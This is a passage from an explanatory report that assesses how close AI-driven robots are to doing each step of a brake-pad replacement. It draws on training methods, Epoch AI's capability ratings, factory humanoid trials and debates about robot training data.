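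Retraining billions of parameters is too slow for practising one awkward movement, so Xu and colleagues leave the large model unchanged and train a much smaller network beside it. The large model proposes a chunk $\tilde{a}$, and the small network changes it to $a$ by minimising

$$L = -Q(x, a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is a compressed summary of the robot's situation, and $Q$ is another small network's estimate of how likely the chunk is to lead to success, and how soon. The second term penalizes straying from the proposal, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

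Physical Intelligence used this method on the screwdriver task and three others, including plugging in an Ethernet cable. The cable task took 15 minutes of robot data, or two hours in total with resets and other overhead. After this training, half of the robot's attempts were faster than any of the human demonstrations, so practice can make a robot faster than the people it learned to imitate.

Starting a caliper bolt would suit this method, because the robot can take the bolt out and try again in the same hole. Learning to loosen rusted bolts this way would use up scrapped cars quickly. Typical attempts at the cable task took 1.3 to 4.6 seconds, so roughly 200 to 700 would fit in 15 minutes. If a scrapped car has eight usable caliper bolts and each allows one attempt, loosening that many bolts would take 25 to 90 cars.

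The person labeling the attempts also has to know which ones succeeded. A cross-threaded bolt or a greasy brake pad may look fine. A wrench that records torque and angle could help detect cross-threaded bolts, but no simple instrument checks where the grease went.

### Practising in simulation

In a simulation, software calculates how the robot and the objects move, so a dropped bolt does no damage and the robot never has to wait for a person to reset the task. A thousand simulated robots practising for one hour get as much experience as one real robot working non-stop for about six weeks. Developers usually vary the objects' weights, friction and positions so that the robot does not depend on one exact setting. Epoch AI reports that the company Skild AI pretrains on simulations of many types of robot. *PRIME W0* (2026) describes JoyAI-RA, a model trained on simulated movements, web data,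 human video and recordings from real robots.

In the brake-pad job, simulation would help most with steps that depend on shape, such as reaching into the wheel arch, lifting off the wheel, and swinging the caliper clear without straining the hose. A carmaker's 3D drawings could supply the shapes for hundreds of models.

Simulation would help least with rust, torn rubber and thin films of grease, whose behaviour is hard to calculate. A robot trained in simulation may also exploit details that the software gets wrong. If simulated bolts always come free smoothly, the robot could learn to pull steadily harder, and would then snap a stuck bolt on a real car. Varying the friction in the simulation prepares the robot for bolts that are stiffer than average, but a bolt that has fused to its nut behaves differently, and the developer has to think of including it.

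### Learning from human video

People already film themselves changing brake pads, and a mechanic could wear a camera all day without slowing down. But a video contains no robot commands. Ai and colleagues describe three ways researchers deal with this. Some train only the part of the model that interprets images. Others estimate how the person's hands moved and have the robot copy the motion. A third group tracks points on the objects through the video. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its robots became able to learn from human video as its models grew.

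In the π0.7 experiments, the robot recordings contained no examples of loading an air fryer or toasting a bagel, though human videos and outside datasets showed similar appliances. The robot could still do both tasks when a person talked it through the steps. Ai and colleagues caution that related skills may appear unnoticed elsewhere in such a large dataset, so it is hard to tell how much the videos contributed.

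For brake jobs, video could teach a robot the order of the steps and what the parts look like on many cars, including rusty parts. It is much less useful for teaching the handwork, because the mechanic's hand often covers the spring clip as it goes in, and video does not show how hard the mechanic pushed. A two-fingered gripper also cannot copy everything that fingers do. Force-sensing gloves would record some of what video misses, but mechanics would have to agree to wear them.

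### Picturing the next step

A picture can show which way round a clip goes and where the gripper should hold it, details that an instruction such as "fit the clip" leaves out. π0.7 can work with a second model that generates images of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. This second model has 14 billion parameters and started as an image generator trained on web data. It takes 1.25 seconds to generate a set of images on four H100 chips, and does so whenever the instruction changes or four seconds have passed.

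These pictures make the controller's task easier, because it only has to work out which movement leads from the current image to the target. The model trained so much faster with them that Ai and colleagues included them in only a quarter of its examples, so that it would also learn to work without them. Other systems rely more on prediction. *PRIME W0* has a video model predict target images for both its planner and its controller, and the company 1X derives robot movements directly from a video generator, according to Epoch AI.

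Predicted images would help a robot seat pads, clips and springs, where success is visible, but they cannot show whether a bolt is tight. They could also mislead the robot on an old car. If a caliper is missing one of its two clips, a generator trained mostly on ordinary brakes might still draw both in place, and the robot would try to match an image that it can't match with the parts on the car.

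### A planner for the controller

Two or three predictions a second are enough to steer an arm, but deciding what to do next takes more computation and happens less often. Many systems therefore split the work between a slower model that plans and a fast controller that carries out each step. In π0.7, the planner has the same design as the controller but outputs text, such as "open the fridge door", which becomes the controller's instruction. Other companies use general language models for planning. Epoch AI reports that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has connected them to OpenAI's models.

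The split makes new jobs easier to teach. A person can talk the robot through an unfamiliar task, one instruction at a time, while the software records each instruction and the images at that moment. The planner then learns from these records to give the instructions itself. Ai and colleagues did this for five tasks without recording any new movements, and the robot did nearly as well on its own as with a person instructing it. A mechanic could coach a robot through the brake-pad job in the same way, and the thirty steps in the table would be a reasonable first script.

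A language model could also look up the torque values and decide whether to call the customer about a torn boot. It would handle the steps that mainly require reasoning, and it could connect the robot to the diagnostic systems that garages already use.

The job also requires memory, because the mechanic must recall at step 20 how the clips sat at step 12, perhaps ten minutes earlier. π0.7 keeps only a few seconds of past camera images, and its planner keeps a list of past instructions, which would not record which way a clip faced. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence described a longer-term memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes. A simpler solution is to photograph the brake before taking it apart, as many people do at home.

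If the controller lacks a skill, such as starting a bolt in its threads, the planner can't make up for it by dividing the work into smaller instructions. The planner also gets little information from the controller, because it works from images and words. A human mechanic who feels a bolt begin to twist changes the plan at once. To do the same, a planner would need the wrench's readings quickly, because a steel bolt that has started to twist can break within another turn.

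## What today's robots can do, by measurement

A video of a robot plugging in a cable shows that it succeeded once, but not how many earlier attempts failed, whether a person was controlling the robot, or whether it could have plugged in a different cable. In early 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence with these questions in mind and rated robots on fourteen tasks (five industrial, six household and three navigation).

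The review covers only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which rules out most factory robots because they follow a script or a remote operator. For each task, Epoch AI assessed the best-performing robot of any shape on its reliability, speed compared with a person's, cost, and how well it handled new objects and places. It then gave the task one of five ratings.

| Rating | What robots have shown |
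|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills, fairly reliably, in a controlled setting |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, in a limited area or on a limited scale |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value, at the quality and safety the field demands |

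Epoch AI's ratings are judgements based on material published by others, because it did not run the robots itself. Most of that material comes from the companies that built the robots, often as short, heavily edited clips.

### Epoch AI's ratings, from warehouse to workshop

The table puts six of the tasks in rough order, from least to most like repairing a car.

| Task | Rating | Strongest evidence |
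|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Handling packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | 95% over an uncut hour, four times slower than a worker |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | 83% at putting laces through eyelets, five times slower than a person |
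| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 99% claimed for connectors that are easy to reach |
| Assembling furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |

Warehouse picking succeeds because the warehouse can be arranged around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items between storage pods and compartments at close to human speed, and grips a bag of sweets more gently than a book. It calls a person when it cannot handle an item. The arm can barely move from its spot, and people stay out of the area where it works. An automated service bay could work similarly, but its robots would also have to take things apart, which warehouse picking does not require.

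The PC task is the closest of the fourteen to working in an engine bay. Epoch AI chose it because the robot has to work in a tight space that it cannot see well. A robot passes if it connects at least three types of cable inside an ordinary desktop case and the computer then starts. No robot had attempted the whole task. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 had plugged in and removed power, USB and network cables, but only on the front of a computer. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability, at human speed. These connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, so the result is impressive if accurate, but they are easier to reach than many of the connectors a mechanic works on.

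For furniture, the robot has to build something like an IKEA dressing table in at most four times the time a person takes, without having trained on that model. The closest attempt is by a Berkeley robot that lifts planks and holds them in position. It works with one type of plank, and the last plank has special handles for the robot to grip. It lacks the skills to use tools, work with varied parts and carry out a plan with many steps, all of which a brake job requires.

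Even in small tasks, robots can fail much more often when objects start out messy. A Google DeepMind robot learned to tie shoelaces from 2,000 demonstrations and succeeded 70% of the time on an "easy" version. It succeeded only 40% of the time on a "messy" version, even with 3,000 demonstrations, and a ten-year-old brake is messy in more ways than a shoe.

Epoch AI finds that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but it does not think speed is the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of a person's speed would do 6.7 hours of human work, nearly a full shift, while one working at a tenth would do two hours. The 43-minute brake-pad job would take about two to seven hours, and the car would occupy a lift the whole time. That might be acceptable overnight, but not while a customer waits.

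Epoch AI considers transfer, the ability to apply a learned skill in new situations, the main obstacle, and companies rarely demonstrate it. Most robots in its review had trained on one task in one setting, and it advises against assuming transfer unless someone has shown it. Laundry and tidying are the exceptions. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and the model could then tidy homes outside its training data. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

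Epoch AI suspects that moving to a new place is easier for robots than handling familiar objects in an unfamiliar state. Nobody had tested whether a robot that loads a dishwasher can still do so when the machine is nearly full, or whether it can clean off dried food. Similarly, a car repair robot might work in a new garage and find that a familiar type of bolt has rusted. The evidence from homes suggests that the robot could manage the new garage, but gives little indication of whether it could handle the rusted bolt.

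### The Robot Olympics

Companies usually choose the tasks their robots perform in public. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household challenges that no company had picked, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. He expected them to take years, but Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

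A task counts as completed here if the robot succeeded at least some of the time. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that its robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and got an average of 72% of the way through a task. The company fine-tuned its general model on a few hours of recordings per task and says it did not do everything it could to raise the success rate. An ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training never succeeded after fine-tuning and got 9% of the way on average. Pretraining on other robot tasks therefore made a large difference, at least with this little data.

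The tool-use event is the most like a mechanic's work. Its bronze task is to clean a window with a spray bottle, which takes a fairly strong trigger finger. The silver task is to make a peanut butter sandwich. According to IEEE Spectrum, which published the challenges, the robot has to pick up a knife and then shift its grip to scoop and spread, which is very hard for a gripper. The gold task is to use a key. Physical Intelligence did all three, and thought the sandwich was harder than the key because spreading takes a delicate, controlled force. A mechanic needs a similar touch to put a thin film of brake grease only on the contact points.

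Two of the gold tasks were physically impossible for the company's robot, regardless of training. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which Holson's rules forbid. The gripper would probably also be too wide for some of the gaps around a caliper.

A robot with better hands seems to have solved one of them quickly. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era said its robot had peeled an orange by hand, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with the tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). The company also claimed its robot was 25% faster at unlocking and 30% faster at turning a sock inside out. The announcement compares speeds, so it is not clear whether the robot succeeds more than half the time.

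### Newer robot models

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model, in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the model can control a humanoid from feet to fingertips, and that a companion model can plan tasks lasting several minutes. Google DeepMind tested it on Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, and on a pair of fixed arms with two-fingered grippers. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the success rates from Google DeepMind's charts.

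| Task | Hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Screwing a light bulb in | Five fingers | 36% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |
| Precise insertion | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Sorting tools into kits | Two-fingered gripper | 78.9% |
| Picking up and placing various objects | Two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |

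The light bulb results are the most relevant to car repair, because bulbs are threaded like bolts. The robot was more than twice as good at removing the bulb as at installing it. Removal is probably easier because the thread is already engaged, whereas to install the bulb the robot has to line it up and find the start of the thread. Mechanics have to refit nearly every fastener they remove, so a robot that could only remove them couldn't finish most repairs. Bulbs are also much easier to remove and install than caliper bolts, because their threads are coarse, they need almost no torque, and they rarely rust in place.

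Grippers did better overall than five-fingered hands, but the two had different tasks, and a gripper might not be able to handle a ziplock bag at all. The table therefore doesn't show which is the better tool.

Apollo 2 was also worse at picking objects up from the floor. With a different five-fingered hand, it succeeded 45.7% of the time there, compared with 68.4% from a table and 76.3% from a shelf. Mechanics who work without a lift do much of a brake job at floor level, and dropped bolts land on the floor.

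In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced an updated model, described in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) as its most capable vision-language-action model. In tests covering more than 200 tasks, it succeeded 30 to 100% more often than the previous version, depending on the task, and was 20 to 30% faster. These are presumably relative gains. If so, and if screwing in a bulb was among the tasks that improved, the model's success rate on that task would now be between 47% and 72%.

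The new model runs on remote servers, which delays its commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. The delay hardly matters when sorting parts but matters more when a bolt starts to cross-thread, although a faster controller on the robot could watch for that.

Progress in transferring skills is harder to judge. The smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples, which would help a company put the same skills on a new garage robot. But garages mostly need robots that can transfer skills from one car to another. AI models still cannot perform a wide range of complex tasks without specific training for them, according to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*.

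Precise insertion at about 90% might raise one of Epoch AI's ratings to "validated in lab" if the objects were new to the robot, as Epoch AI's definition of the task requires. None of the newer results described here involves working inside a PC case or building furniture, so they give no reason to change the ratings for those two tasks.

The scores for these models come from Google DeepMind, which built them, and Humanoid Guide notes that there are no independent test results. Companies' results would be easier to compare if every robot were tested on the same parts. Epoch AI recommends an assembly challenge run by the US standards agency NIST and a cable-routing task from a benchmark called Manipulation-Net. NIST and others also planned humanoid challenges for a conference in California in December 2026, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new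 Helix 02 brain*.

### Humanoids in car factories

Car factories are testing humanoid robots on working production lines with deadlines to meet. Factory work varies far less than repair, so a robot that struggles there would almost certainly struggle in a garage.

The electronics and car maker Xiaomi has published some of the most detailed figures. In March 2026 its humanoids worked on their own for three hours at a station that fits self-tapping nuts, and succeeded 90.2% of the time within the line's 76-second cycle. By July the success rate was 98%, one percentage point below human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). If each cycle is one attempt, failures fell from about 14 to about 3 in a three-hour run of 142 attempts.

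The robot only takes each nut from a feeder and places it in a fixture, and the station then tightens it, as Robotics & Automation News (2026) explains. Xiaomi says that even placing the nuts is difficult because of their internal shape. It gave no cycle time, number of parts, or level of autonomy with the July figure, as Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out. By then, Xiaomi's robots also had two new jobs, sorting side panels for centre consoles and folding parts bins, and succeeded at each 90% of the time.

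BMW has the longest record. At its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid called Figure 02 loaded sheet-metal parts for about 1,250 hours in 2025. It placed more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars, according to *BMW Aktie* (2026), an article for investors. That is about one part every 50 seconds. Volný's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that carmakers publish almost no comparisons with human cycle times, so these figures measure the robot's endurance but not how it compares with a worker.

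BMW's figures also suggest that the robot was often idle. The trial lasted ten months, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Working every shift would have come to about 2,200 hours, and the robot worked a little under 60% of that. The trial may have started slowly, or the robot may have needed a lot of maintenance.

Figure 02 did one task in a space BMW had prepared for it. Volný reports that humanoids slow down or stop completely when a part or its position changes, or when something unexpected happens. All of these happen on most garage jobs. Renault, which also plans to use humanoids, has said publicly that human dexterity and decision speed are still irreplaceable.

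BMW has since moved on to battery assembly in Leipzig, with a wheeled humanoid called AEON. That work is closer to a mechanic's, but BMW does not seem to have published a success rate. AEON can carry only 10 kg, according to За рулём's *Роботы выходят на автозаводы*, so it could not lift a typical car wheel with its tyre on.

Mercedes-Benz tested Apollo 2 with Gemini Robotics 2.5 at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked loose metal parts out of containers and arranged them in the order the cars on the line would need them. They succeeded 96% of the time and could correct their movements when something went wrong, according to Világgazdaság's *Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (2026). UA.News describes this as assembling components, which overstates how close the task was to a mechanic's work. Both plants are still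 running trials.

Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said that closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult. Carolina Parada, who heads the company's robotics work, said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks. Factories can choose accuracy, but a garage needs both, so this trade-off affects car repair more than most uses of robots.

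Hyundai and Tesla have published less. Hyundai tried out Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in October 2025 and plans to put it to work from 2028, first sorting and carrying parts and later doing assembly. Atlas can lift 50 kg, enough for a wheel. Tesla is testing its Optimus robots at several of its plants, according to За рулём, but there seem to be no published success rates for them. Epoch AI found a demonstration in Tesla's own training warehouse in which Optimus dropped a bag of rubbish into a bin.

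Some factory robots are already very precise. A battery-line robot at SAIC-GM, General Motors' Chinese joint venture, positions itself to within 0.1 mm and handles a battery cell in about two seconds, according to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). That precision would be enough to start many bolts if the robot knew exactly where the hole was and which way it faced.

### Who measured, and who was in control

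Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell the robots or have invested in them. The companies may be honest, but they can choose the task, the parts and the day, and decide what counts as a success. One of the few outside measurements is modest. Journalists visited a plant near Madrid where Novares, a maker of plastic car parts, was trying out a robot from the Chinese company Unitree. In Le Café du Geek's *On a vu un robot humanoïde travailler dans une usine automobile*, they report timing the robot as it moved identical parts from a conveyor into a crate.

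The robot took about 15 seconds per part, at least three times as long as a worker. It moved quickly but stood still for several seconds between parts while it worked out what to do next. The journalists saw no mistakes. They pointed out that an ordinary factory arm could do this job, and that Novares is interested in a machine that can do several. A second robot of the same model was carrying full crates to a pallet about ten metres away. Both the speed and the lack of errors fit Epoch AI's overall picture, though this was only one visit.

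The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that experts doubt humanoids will improve factory efficiency as much as their supporters expect.

Whether a person was controlling the robot also matters. Epoch AI left out teleoperated work, which it sometimes had to identify from footage. For example, it concluded that 1X's humanoid did not appear to be working by itself in a video of it watering plants. Loki Robotics said its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but that many unusual situations needed a remote operator.

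Loki's arrangement is much like supervised general repair. That milestone allows outside help with at most two jobs in ten, so it would be useful to know how often the operators stepped in.

Mercedes staff trained the Apollo robots at the company's Berlin plant partly by remote control, according to За рулём, but robots trained this way may still work alone afterwards.

### The brake-pad job, step by step

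The table compares the thirty steps of the brake-pad job with these results and with those of the tyre machines, diagnostic tools and touch experiments. "Demonstrated" means a machine has done the step, or something very like it, in varied cases. "Fixed setting" means a machine has done it only in a purpose-built station, a factory or a laboratory, or only with a few known objects. "Not shown" means none of these machines has done the step on a car or something close to it. Other laboratories may have shown some of these steps, especially undoing fasteners, because recyclers also want robots that can take things apart.

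| Steps | Rating | Closest result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: look up the procedure and parts | Demonstrated | AI assistants that search repair procedures |
| 7, 16: decide what needs replacing | Demonstrated | Software can apply the manual's limits, once it has the measurements |
| 3: raise the car | Fixed setting | The automatic lift in RoboTire's bay |
| 2, 4, 27: take the wheel off and refit it | Fixed setting | RoboTire's arms and cameras |
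| 5, 6: measure the pads, inspect the disc | Fixed setting | SmartBay's brake cameras |
| 18: check that new parts match the old | Fixed setting | Apollo 2 sorting metal parts, 96% |
| 21: slide the new pads in | Fixed setting | Precise insertion with a gripper, 89.6% |
| 24: start the caliper bolt | Fixed setting | Threading in the laboratory; screwing in a bulb, 36% |
| 25, 29: tighten to the right torque | Fixed setting | Automatic fastening stations in factories |
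| 8, 26: free and refit the hose bracket | Not shown | Plugging in battery connectors on flexible cables |
| 9: loosen the caliper bolt | Not shown | Unscrewing a light bulb, 92% |
| 10, 23: move the caliper away and back | Not shown | Loading sheet-metal parts |
| 11: pull out the old pads | Not shown | Unplugging cables from the front of a computer |
| 12, 20, 22: unhook and fit springs and clips | Not shown | Putting earphones into their case |
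| 13: brush out rust and dirt | Not shown | Washing a greasy pan |
| 14: look for torn rubber boots | Not shown | Cameras that inspect the underside of cars |
| 15, 28: feel for binding, a firm pedal and drag | Not shown | Touch-sensing robots that fit plugs |
| 17: push the piston back | Not shown | Nothing close |
| 19: spread a thin film of grease | Not shown | Spreading peanut butter |
| 30: test drive | Not shown | Self-driving cars, which do not judge a repair |

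Machines have demonstrated three of the steps, done eleven more in a fixed setting, and not demonstrated the other sixteen. The three demonstrated steps mainly require reasoning, and software does them without touching the car. The sixteen undemonstrated steps include all of steps 8 to 15, which come between taking off the wheel and deciding what to replace, when the mechanic is working on old parts in a small space.

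Robots are probably much closer to doing some of the sixteen than others. A robot that can unplug a cable could probably learn to pull out a loose brake pad, and Physical Intelligence used only a few hours of recordings per task, which suggests that the training would take little effort. Pushing back a piston needs a steady, strong squeeze, which a simple tool already provides. Loosening an old caliper bolt is harder to predict from these results, because none of the robots had to turn anything that was stuck.

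## Can learning from data master physical work

Roboticists disagree about whether robots can learn from recordings alone to do the missing steps of the brake-pad job, such as loosening a stuck bolt or hooking a spring into place. At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them debated whether data will solve robotics, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Daniela Rus of MIT said that physical models work well in controlled settings, but that their assumptions fail elsewhere and robots then need experience. Her colleague Leslie Kaelbling answered that without models, "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine the two approaches.

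The strength of the sceptics' arguments depends on the kind of system they criticise. A narrow system learns one task from recordings of that task, while a broad system, such as a robot foundation model, first learns from many other tasks and places.

### Recording touch

Neural networks have learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from large numbers of examples, and many companies expect robots to learn dexterity the same way, from enough recordings of people's hands. Brooks replies that for speech, images and text, engineers already had a good way to capture the signal and pick out the useful part.

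Speech software, for example, usually cuts a recording into frames about 25 milliseconds long and learns from the strength of different frequencies in each, rather than from the raw sound. These methods grew out of work by telephone engineers, who needed to fit more calls onto a wire while keeping the speech understandable. Image software gets its pixels arranged in a grid, and the classic design looks for the same small patterns all over the picture, an idea that came from studies of cat and monkey brains. Language models get text already split into common fragments, drawn from a set of about 50,000 for English.

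Telephones, cameras and writing let people hear, see or read something from another place or time. Brooks points out that there is no such technology for touch. Nobody can record what a mechanic feels as a clip snaps into place and play it back for someone else to feel. He concludes that companies training robots on video alone are collecting the wrong data.

His argument has three premises: that learning needs a well-captured signal, that dexterity needs touch, and that nobody can capture touch.

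The premise about the signal is sound, since no network can learn from a signal that nobody recorded. But engineers' preparation may matter less than Brooks suggests. Many newer image models drop the built-in search for small patterns and learn more from data, though they still need the images.

The premise that dexterity needs touch is weaker. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of video from head-worn cameras. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into movements of a robot hand with 22 joints. The robot's inputs were images from three cameras and the positions of its own joints. After further training on 20 to 100 remote-controlled demonstrations per task, it could sort cards, use tongs, unscrew bottle caps and move liquid with a syringe. Pretraining on the human video raised its average success rate by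 54%.

The details of the hand movements mattered. When Zheng and colleagues gave the model only wrist movements, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

*Motus2* (2026) reports an even larger effect on five other tasks. A model trained without the human video failed every trial, while one trained with it succeeded in 51% of trials. Further training on robot recordings raised this to 84%. The robot screwed in a light bulb in 18 of 20 trials.

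These results show that robots can learn more dexterity from video than Brooks expected. But the tasks take little force, and the cameras can see most of what matters. A mechanic often has to fit a spring behind a caliper, where neither a person nor a wrist camera can see it.

People can also manage with less touch. The woman with numbed fingertips eventually lit her match. People who have lost an arm can weld and farm with a prosthesis that ends in a split metal hook. The hook has no skin, but they feel some of the force through the cable that works it. A force sensor in a robot's wrist gives similar information, and the robot that turned a key without force sensing managed with even less.

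Researchers are beginning to capture touch. Rus's laboratory records people's fingertip pressure, joint torque and gaze direction while they cook, according to MIT CSAIL. Brooks himself describes a device from another MIT group that holds a robot hand about 10 cm from a person's hand. The person moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels the forces at its joints, while sensors on the robot's fingers record the contact. These datasets are still tiny compared with the video datasets.

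Bolts are an exception, because a wrench that logs torque and angle already captures much of what a mechanic feels when turning one. Garages can store these readings, share them and compare them across bolts. No equally simple instrument records what a mechanic feels when seating a clip or sliding a guide pin to check whether it binds.

Brooks also objects to what robots learn. Most systems learn to map sensor readings from one moment to the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go. Robots such as π0.7 now have a planner, but it gets little information about touch.

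Brooks's argument therefore applies to broad systems as well as narrow ones, but only for work that the robot has to do by feel. Even a million more hours of video would not show how hard the hands pressed. Russ Tedrake, who argued for data in the Atlanta debate, also thinks robots need sensors for force and touch.

### The 100,000-year gap

Another objection is that even if robots collect the right data, they have far too little of it. The best-known estimate is by Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data that trains a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, collected in under a year.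 At that rate, he writes, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

Goldberg does not show the conversion from data to time, which he credits to a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, gives figures that make it possible to reproduce. Language models divide text into tokens, at about 1.3 tokens per word, and a decent adult reader manages about 300 words a minute. Someone who read day and night for a year would therefore get through

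$$300 \times 1.3 \times 60 \times 8{,}766 \approx 205 \text{ million tokens}$$

where 8,766 is the number of hours in a year. At this speed, 100,000 years of reading is about 20 trillion tokens. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on how much data AI needs, says the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which would take from 50,000 to 500,000 years to read. Goldberg's estimate is therefore reasonable for text, and could be too low. It is less clear that it measures what robots need.

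The comparison rests on four assumptions:

- An hour of robot data is worth as much as an hour of reading.
- A robot needs as much data as a language model.
- Only data from robots counts.
- People will keep collecting robot data at the 2025 rate.

The assumption about the rate has already proved wrong. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of real manipulation data from homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company's *GEN-1*, which came out five months later according to The Robot Report, reports half a million hours, or 57 years. If the company collected the difference in those five months, it was adding about 63 years of data per year. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years of data would still take about 1,600 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about eleven.

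Estimates of how much robot manipulation data exists are uncertain. The Robot Report cites an investor's estimate of roughly 300,000 hours worldwide, but Generalist AI says it has more than that by itself. The investor may have counted only some kinds of data, or the estimate may be out of date.

Treating an hour of robot data as equal to an hour of text probably makes the gap look too small. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* points out that a second of video of a gripper approaching a cup contains much less information than 30 tokens of text. But it also quotes Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, who thinks training sets that combine images and text are a better comparison. By his company's count, the gap to those sets was a factor of 10 to 100.

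It is also doubtful that robots need as much data as language models. A garage robot doesn't have to write about tax law or medieval poetry, and robot models start from vision-language models that can already recognize a caliper. But Goldberg said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that physical work is more complex than language, so robots may need more data.

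### Closing the gap with other data

Most researchers reject the assumption that only robot data counts. A blog post, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, calculates how other data could help. Its target is 2 trillion tokens, about what the language model Llama 2 was trained on. At an assumed ten useful tokens a second, one robot would need about 6,300 years of continuous work to produce that much. The post raises this to 70,000 years to allow for downtime and useless recordings.

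The post then assumes that 1,000 robots share the work, and that every year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video:

$$\frac{70{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 10 \times 10} = 0.7 \text{ years}$$

Dividing by ten twice is too generous, because one year of data from a robot, ten from simulation and ten from video make 21 years, not 100. If the three kinds simply add up, collecting the data would take 70,000 / (1,000 × 21), or about 3.3 years. That still supports the post's conclusion that a company with about a billion dollars could do it in a few years. But today's leading language models train on at least five times as much text as the post's target, and matching them would take the same robots at least 17 years.

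One caveat in the post is that its kinds of data may not be interchangeable. If the hard part of robotics is what happens between the gripper and the object, video and simulation may not replace much robot data. Goldberg thinks so. He says simulation works for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but is unreliable for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

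Goldberg is also pessimistic about video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but he does not expect anyone to be able to extract exact 3D finger movements from it in the foreseeable future. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that exact movements may not be necessary. They estimated most hand positions with ordinary software and describe the estimates as noisy, yet the robot improved with more video.

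Goldberg's own solution is to put robots to work and record what they do. He wants engineers to combine learning with traditional methods, such as geometric planning and standard controllers, to make robots reliable enough to sell. The robots then collect data every day, which helps them improve and learn related jobs. Ambi Robotics collected 22 years of robot data in four years, while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. A human operator helps when a machine drops a package, which happens a few times an hour.

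This strategy would suit garages. A tyre station could record every wheel it handles, and its maker could then add brake inspection and, later, brake pad replacement. But 22 years of recordings of package sorting are much less varied than the same amount covering many different tasks, and a tyre station's recordings would also lack variety.

The roughly 805,600 mechanics in the United States work about 1.7 billion hours a year if each works full time. If 1% of them wore cameras for one year, they would record about 800 times as much video as Zheng and colleagues used. About 11.5% of that video, or roughly 2,400 hours, came from repair services, which is little more than one person's working year. Many of those recordings probably came from shops that repair electronics or furniture, since these were among the most common settings.

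Narrow systems may need only a few hours of recordings, so the data gap is an argument only against broad systems that have to learn everything from robot data, and no leading company is building one. The gap would remain a serious problem if robots turned out to learn little about force from human video.

### What more data has bought so far

Several groups have measured how robot models improve as their training data grows. Zheng and colleagues trained copies of their model on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, then tested how well each predicted hand movements in videos it had not seen. The prediction error $L$ fitted a simple formula almost perfectly:

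$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

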